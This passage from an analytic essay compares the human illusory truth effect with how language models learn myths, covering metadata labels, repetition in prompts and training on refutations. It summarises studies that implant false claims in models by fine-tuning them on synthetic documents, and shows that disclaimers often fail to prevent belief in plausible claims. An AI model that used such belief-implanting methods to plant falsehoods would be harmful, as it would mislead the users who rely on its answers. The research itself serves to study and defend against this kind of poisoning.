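A model that learned what the label means from famous myths might then discount a labelled claim that no other page refutes. Labels would be most valuable for such claims, because models seem most at risk from myths that few people have refuted. The second stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment tested this kind of transfer, but the gap they found was small. In the first stage, the model even learned some of the unreliable definitions that the other text contradicted, and its answers became slightly worse.

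A model could also learn the wrong meaning for a label. It can only compare labelled claims with the rest of its training text, not with the truth. If most pages about magnet therapy say that it treats arthritis, a "debunked" label on that claim will look like a mistake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could make bad sources look consistent, and therefore reliable.

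Developers would also have to decide how much text each label covers. A website's address is readily available as a label, but both careful and careless websites can mix facts with myths. A single label for a whole page would also misdescribe a refutation, which contains both a myth and its correction. Korbak and colleagues found that labels on individual sentences or lines worked substantially better than labels on whole documents. Labeling myths this way would require fact-checking every sentence, at least on pages that discuss them.

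### Prompts without a label

When a prompt has no label, the model has to infer what kind of source it is continuing. *Steerable by Design* (2026) expresses this as a weighted average:

p(next word | prompt) = Σ p(next word | prompt, source) × p(source | prompt)

The sum is over all the sources the text could come from. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two sources, and the model completes "People use only" with the myth 2 percent of the time for a "supported" source and 90 percent of the time for a "debunked" one.

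| Prompt | Probability of a "debunked" source | Probability of the myth |
|---|---|---|
| Has the label "supported" | 0% | 2% |
| Neutral, no label | 10% | 11% |
| Written like a conspiracy site, no label | 60% | 55% |

The model's knowledge is the same in all three rows. Only its estimate of the source differs, and the prompt can change that estimate. This could help explain why Jia and colleagues' models supported medical misconceptions more often when a question was worded as if they were true. The formula also assumes that training on labelled articles doesn't change the model's other predictions. If training also makes the myth more likely in text without the label, as in the earlier toy model, the 2 percent figure will rise.

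Labels in training can make a model worse at inferring the source. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on an artificial language with 32 possible grammars. A full label listed the five choices that determined the grammar, and a partial label listed three of them. Half of the training sentences had labels. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of an unlabeled sentence and checked whether they completed it grammatically.

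| Labels in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Partial | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Full | 0% | 74% | 83% |

When prompts contained only five symbols, the models trained with labels almost always failed. Tests of their internal activity showed that they could not identify the grammar from so little text, though the model trained without labels could. With longer prompts the difference mostly disappeared, and training with partial labels gave slightly better results than training with none. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi similarly found that source addresses improved test results only with longer prompts.

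Questions about myths tend to be short. "How much of our brains do we use?" gives few clues about where its answer might appear, so a model that had learned to rely on labels might do badly on such questions. But an artificial grammar has no equivalent of common knowledge about the brain, and a chatbot's later training gives it a strong default for how to answer.

Gao and colleagues tested several ways of preparing a model for prompts without labels.

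| Training documents | Average score without a label |
|---|---|
| None labelled | 55.7% |
| All labelled | 50.3% |
| 90 percent labelled, mixed throughout | 56.4% |
| First 90 percent labelled, last 10 percent not | 56.7% |

When every training document had a label, performance without one dropped sharply. Gao and colleagues solved this problem by adding a final training phase without labels. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), suggests that models trained with "good" and "bad" markers lost some general ability for a similar reason, because text without markers was unlike anything in their training data.

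If that last phase included the debunked articles with their labels removed, the model would finish its training on unlabeled myths. Pages that state the truth would be safer, and would show the model what to write when there is no label.

A developer could also put the label after the article and train the model to predict it. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that a three-level quality score, which had not helped when placed before a document, gave a modest benefit when placed after it. With the label after the article, the model would learn to recognize debunked claims without needing a label in the prompt. But it would also train on the myth's words with no warning before them, as it does when a refutation states the myth first.

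The simplest solution may be for the developer to add the label to every conversation. Korbak and colleagues did this with the "good" marker, and adding the right web address improved the answers of Gao and colleagues' model. This would not help if the model endorsed the myth regardless of the label. In *Believe It or Not*, the tag and the added web pages kept the claim out of many unrelated answers, but the model still endorsed it about as strongly when asked about it directly without the tag.

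## Where the human analogy holds and where it breaks down

Most of the training experiments on models borrow little from psychology beyond their research question, but tests that repeat a statement in a model's prompt also copy the procedure psychologists use to measure the illusory truth effect.

### Repeating a statement in a prompt

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment on 1,000 people and on 1,000 simulated participants, each a separate run of a version of GPT-3. Every participant rated 32 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome", for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful it was). They then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first.

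Rating a statement for something other than truth led both people and GPT-3 to rate it as truer later. For a statement that would otherwise have scored in the middle of the six-point scale, the truth rating rose by 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3. Ratings of interest, importance and sentiment did not rise significantly for either.

When the first rating was also of truth, neither people nor GPT-3 rated the statement truer the second time. In people, this fits the finding that judging truth at first exposure weakens the effect of repetition. GPT-3 could have repeated its earlier ratings, because the second prompt listed them. Although the averages were similar, people and GPT-3 rated some statements very differently. GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the maximum, while people gave it 2.0.

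In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four newer models on the same 100 statements and found a different pattern in each. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. In the same conversation, the model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones.

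| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues see a clear illusory truth effect in Gemma, whose truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, and a small one in Llama. They attribute Qwen's result to the mere exposure effect, in which familiarity raises ratings of every kind. Both Gemma and Qwen rated repeated statements about one point higher for truth, so for anyone worried about myths, the difference between the two models matters less than it seems.

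The study's 336,000 ratings contain less information than 336,000 independent ratings would. Identical reruns gave nearly the same ratings, and the surrounding posts accounted for 25 percent of the variation, about as much as the statement itself (24 percent). The models could also comment on posts or reshare them, so a high rating may partly reflect agreement with their own earlier comments.

Repetition can even outweigh the credibility of a claim's source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, organization or event, and asked which value was right. The models tended to prefer a table from a government agency to one from a social media user. When the prompt showed the same user's table twice, every model switched to the user's version, although the second copy added no evidence. When two users agreed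 but the prompt contained only one copy of their table, the models still preferred the government's version.

### Why this says little about training

In all of these tests, the repeated statement was still in the prompt when the model answered. The model could draw on every copy directly, whereas people in the original experiments had to rely on memory.

Griffin and colleagues considered two designs without this problem. One was to collect the two sets of ratings in separate conversations, but GPT-3 keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so there would certainly have been no effect. The other was to fine-tune GPT-3 on the statements first, which they thought was worth investigating but more like asking people about facts they had learned at school.

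Models also treat a claim in a prompt differently from one they learned in training. For each false claim, *Believe It or Not* used the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts written by another model. Prompted models applied the claims in practical tasks, as trained models did. But they often abandoned a claim when challenged, whereas trained models mostly kept the plausible ones.

Sutradhar and Roger found a similar difference inside the models. Words such as "false" came up often in a model's internal activity when the prompt stated a false claim, but not after the model was trained on documents supporting that claim. After this training, they still came up often for other false claims. The internal evidence is mixed, however, because a simple truth classifier in *Believe It or Not* labelled most prompted claims as true too.

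Training can also change how a model responds to repetition in a prompt. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and told it to consider the credibility of sources. In one comparison, this cut the influence of repetition from 46 to 10 percentage points. The effect of repetition in a prompt therefore does not show how much a model learned from claims repeated in its training text, whether that effect is strong, as in Gemma, or absent, as in GPT-5-nano.

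### What an exposure does to a person and to a model

A person who reads a refutation keeps some memory of the occasion and also a vaguer sense of having met the claim before. Training may leave a model with something like that vague sense but no memory of the occasion. *Believe It or Not* told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. Some named the subject of their training documents. When told instead that the information was true, the models named the subject about as often. Training had made them more likely to bring up the subject, but they did not seem to be using any record of whether the information was true. This resembles what psychologists call familiarity, although the training documents had no disclaimers marking the claims as false, so the models had no such label to forget.

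People and models differ more in how understanding a denial affects what they retain. People who see a statement marked as false later rate it, on average, as less true than a new one. Models can recognize a disclaimer and still learn a plausible claim from the article below it. The original Llama model rated the training documents on most subjects as highly artificial but learned from them anyway. Training the model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about how researchers implant false claims didn't help either. People are similar in this respect, since general warnings do little to protect them from the illusory truth effect.

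Models can learn to discount claims that carry a particular label. In the experiments with random tags, they learned somewhat less from definitions whose tag had proved unreliable. But a label affects what a model retains only if something in its training has given the label that role, whereas people already know what "false" means for their own beliefs when they read a refutation.

Repeated exposure affects people and models very differently. People's truth ratings rise most the first time they see a claim and soon level off, whereas models in *Believe It or Not* usually needed thousands of documents before they endorsed one. With the amount of training held fixed, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 did not weaken endorsement of plausible claims, but it cut endorsement of one egregious claim from 80 to 50 percent.

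The analogy holds better for plausibility. Repetition has less effect on people when a falsehood is implausible, and disclaimers protected models only from egregious claims. Prior knowledge might explain both effects, although larger models, which generally know more, endorsed the falsehoods at least as strongly as smaller models did in tests of six implanted claims. Larger models may also learn more from each false document, which could cancel out the benefit of knowing more.

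Belief is in some ways easier to measure in models than in people. Asking people about a myth exposes them to it, but asking a model leaves its weights unchanged, so researchers can ask the same model a thousand questions. They can also compare it with a copy that differs only in its training text. But a model's answers are harder to interpret, because a person who rates a statement as true is usually reporting an opinion, while a model told to act as a social media user may be predicting what such a user would say.

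### Is an ignored disclaimer like a forgotten label?

The most tempting parallel is between a person who has forgotten that a claim was false and a model that endorses a claim despite the disclaimers in its training documents, because both have retained the claim without the information that it is false.

The evidence for forgetting in people is fairly good. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues found in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (2023) that belief drifts back further in people who remember fewer of the corrections. Wahlheim and colleagues describe related experiments with news headlines, in which people recalled fewer true details and more false ones when they did not remember that a headline had been corrected.

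If models forgot disclaimers the way people do, a disclaimer should work at first and fail later. With plausible claims, it did not work even at first. Models endorsed the claims in tests after training on thousands of documents that all carried the disclaimer. Forgetting would explain this only if models forgot the disclaimer while each new document was repeating it. A more conspicuous disclaimer should also have been harder to forget, but it worked no better.

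The failure therefore seems to happen at a different stage in models. People take in the label and use it but lose access to it over time, whereas models appear never to connect it with what they learn from the rest of the document. A closer human comparison might be someone who skips the warning at the top of an article, although a model does use the warning when asked directly about the document.

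The continued influence effect is another possible comparison. In the warehouse experiment, nearly all the students remembered the denial but still used the false explanation. Researchers could test which comparison fits better by training a model on labelled documents and asking it whether those documents called the claim false. The model would resemble the students if it answered yes but still relied on the claim, and a person who has forgotten the label if it answered no but rejected the claim after a reminder.

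### Which predictions carry over

Some advice from research on people also makes sense for training, though often for different reasons.

| Prediction from research on people | Does it apply to training? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an obscure claim changes more than repeating a famous one | Probably | A model already predicts a famous myth's words, so training on them changes little |
| A correction should include the right fact | Probably | Training then makes the fact more likely too |
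| Specific warnings work better than general ones | Uncertain | A disclaimer that named the false claim still failed for plausible claims |
| Stating the myth first does no harm | Doubtful | A later denial cannot affect how the model predicts the myth |
| Distracted or older readers are at greater risk | No clear equivalent | These risks come from limits on human attention and memory |
| The benefit of a correction fades within weeks | Not directly | A model's weights do not change with time |

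The most important difference is delay, which the human theory of backfire depends on. A saved copy of a model will process a refutation next year exactly as it does today. The nearest equivalent to delay is further training, whose effect depends on what the new text contains. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training a model on unrelated text, the model became more likely to begin its answers with the false capitals it had learned.

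Next-token training also has no obvious counterpart to the difference between remembering a particular occasion of hearing a claim and merely finding the claim familiar. Later pages that refute the brain myth would reinforce both the claim and its denial, while pages by people who believe it would reinforce only the claim. How long a correction lasts would therefore depend on the rest of the training data.

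### Does successful debunking make refutations safe for training?

Corrections rarely backfire in people, so it is also tempting to conclude that refutations are safe as training text. A simple formula shows what this conclusion leaves out. Let A be the probability that someone accepts the myth after reading the refutation if the denial has no effect, and R the probability that the denial makes them reject it. They end up accepting the myth with probability:

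(1 − R) × A

A refutation backfires if people who read it are more likely to accept the myth than people who read nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of people would accept a myth anyway, and that reading it raises this to 40 percent when the denial has no effect. The refutation then backfires only if the denial works less than 25 percent of the time, so people can forget most of the denials they read and still be no more likely to accept the myths.

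Suppose that a model starts with a 5 percent chance of endorsing an obscure claim, and that training on thousands of documents containing it would raise this to 95 percent if their denials had no effect. The training will make the model more likely to endorse the claim unless the denials work about 95 percent of the time. A rise this large is realistic for articles that argue for the claim. It is much less likely for a few refutations, which mostly argue against it, and for a famous myth the rise might be close to zero. We cannot learn how large the rise would be in a model, or how often the denials would work, by testing people.

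The human results are also not reassuring enough to support the conclusion. When Ecker and colleagues corrected claims that people had never heard, belief a week later was usually about the same as in people who had seen nothing. The corrections therefore did little harm, but the result doesn't show a lasting benefit. Participants also read only a few short corrections, each recognizable as a correction.

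The disclaimer experiments used articles in favour of a claim, so concluding from them that refutations are dangerous would be the opposite mistake. To know how refutations affect models, we need evidence from models trained on them.

### Whether to keep the analogy

Griffin and colleagues defend using models to study people by comparing the models to laboratory mice, which help researchers study how drugs affect people despite the differences between the species. Supporters of the analogy can argue similarly for using research on people to study models. That research suggests which claims to test and what to measure, and it has already exposed errors that are easy to repeat, such as mistaking a partly effective correction for a backfire. It also suggests looking beyond direct questions, which would not have revealed how badly Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models played the capitals game.

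That example also shows how the analogy can mislead. Calling the result "continued influence" would suggest a cause that the evidence does not support, because the models rarely chose the false capitals.

The strongest reason to drop the analogy is that researchers can study models directly. They use mice because experiments on people are slow, expensive and ethically restricted, but they can train copies of a small model on whatever text they like. The analogy is also too flexible, because it can explain a disclaimer's success or failure by saying that the model "remembered" or "forgot" the label. Bouleimen and colleagues found four patterns, which show that results do not carry over reliably even from one model to another.

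These objections rule out using human results as evidence of what training will do. They are weaker against using those results as a source of hypotheses, provided that a hypothesis predicts something we would not expect from the training objective alone. The forgetting account predicts that a model trained on refutations of an obscure claim will at first endorse the claim less than an untreated copy does, but will endorse it more after both copies continue training on unrelated text. Next-token prediction alone gives no reason to expect this reversal, so finding it would be evidence that models lose a denial sooner than the claim it denies.
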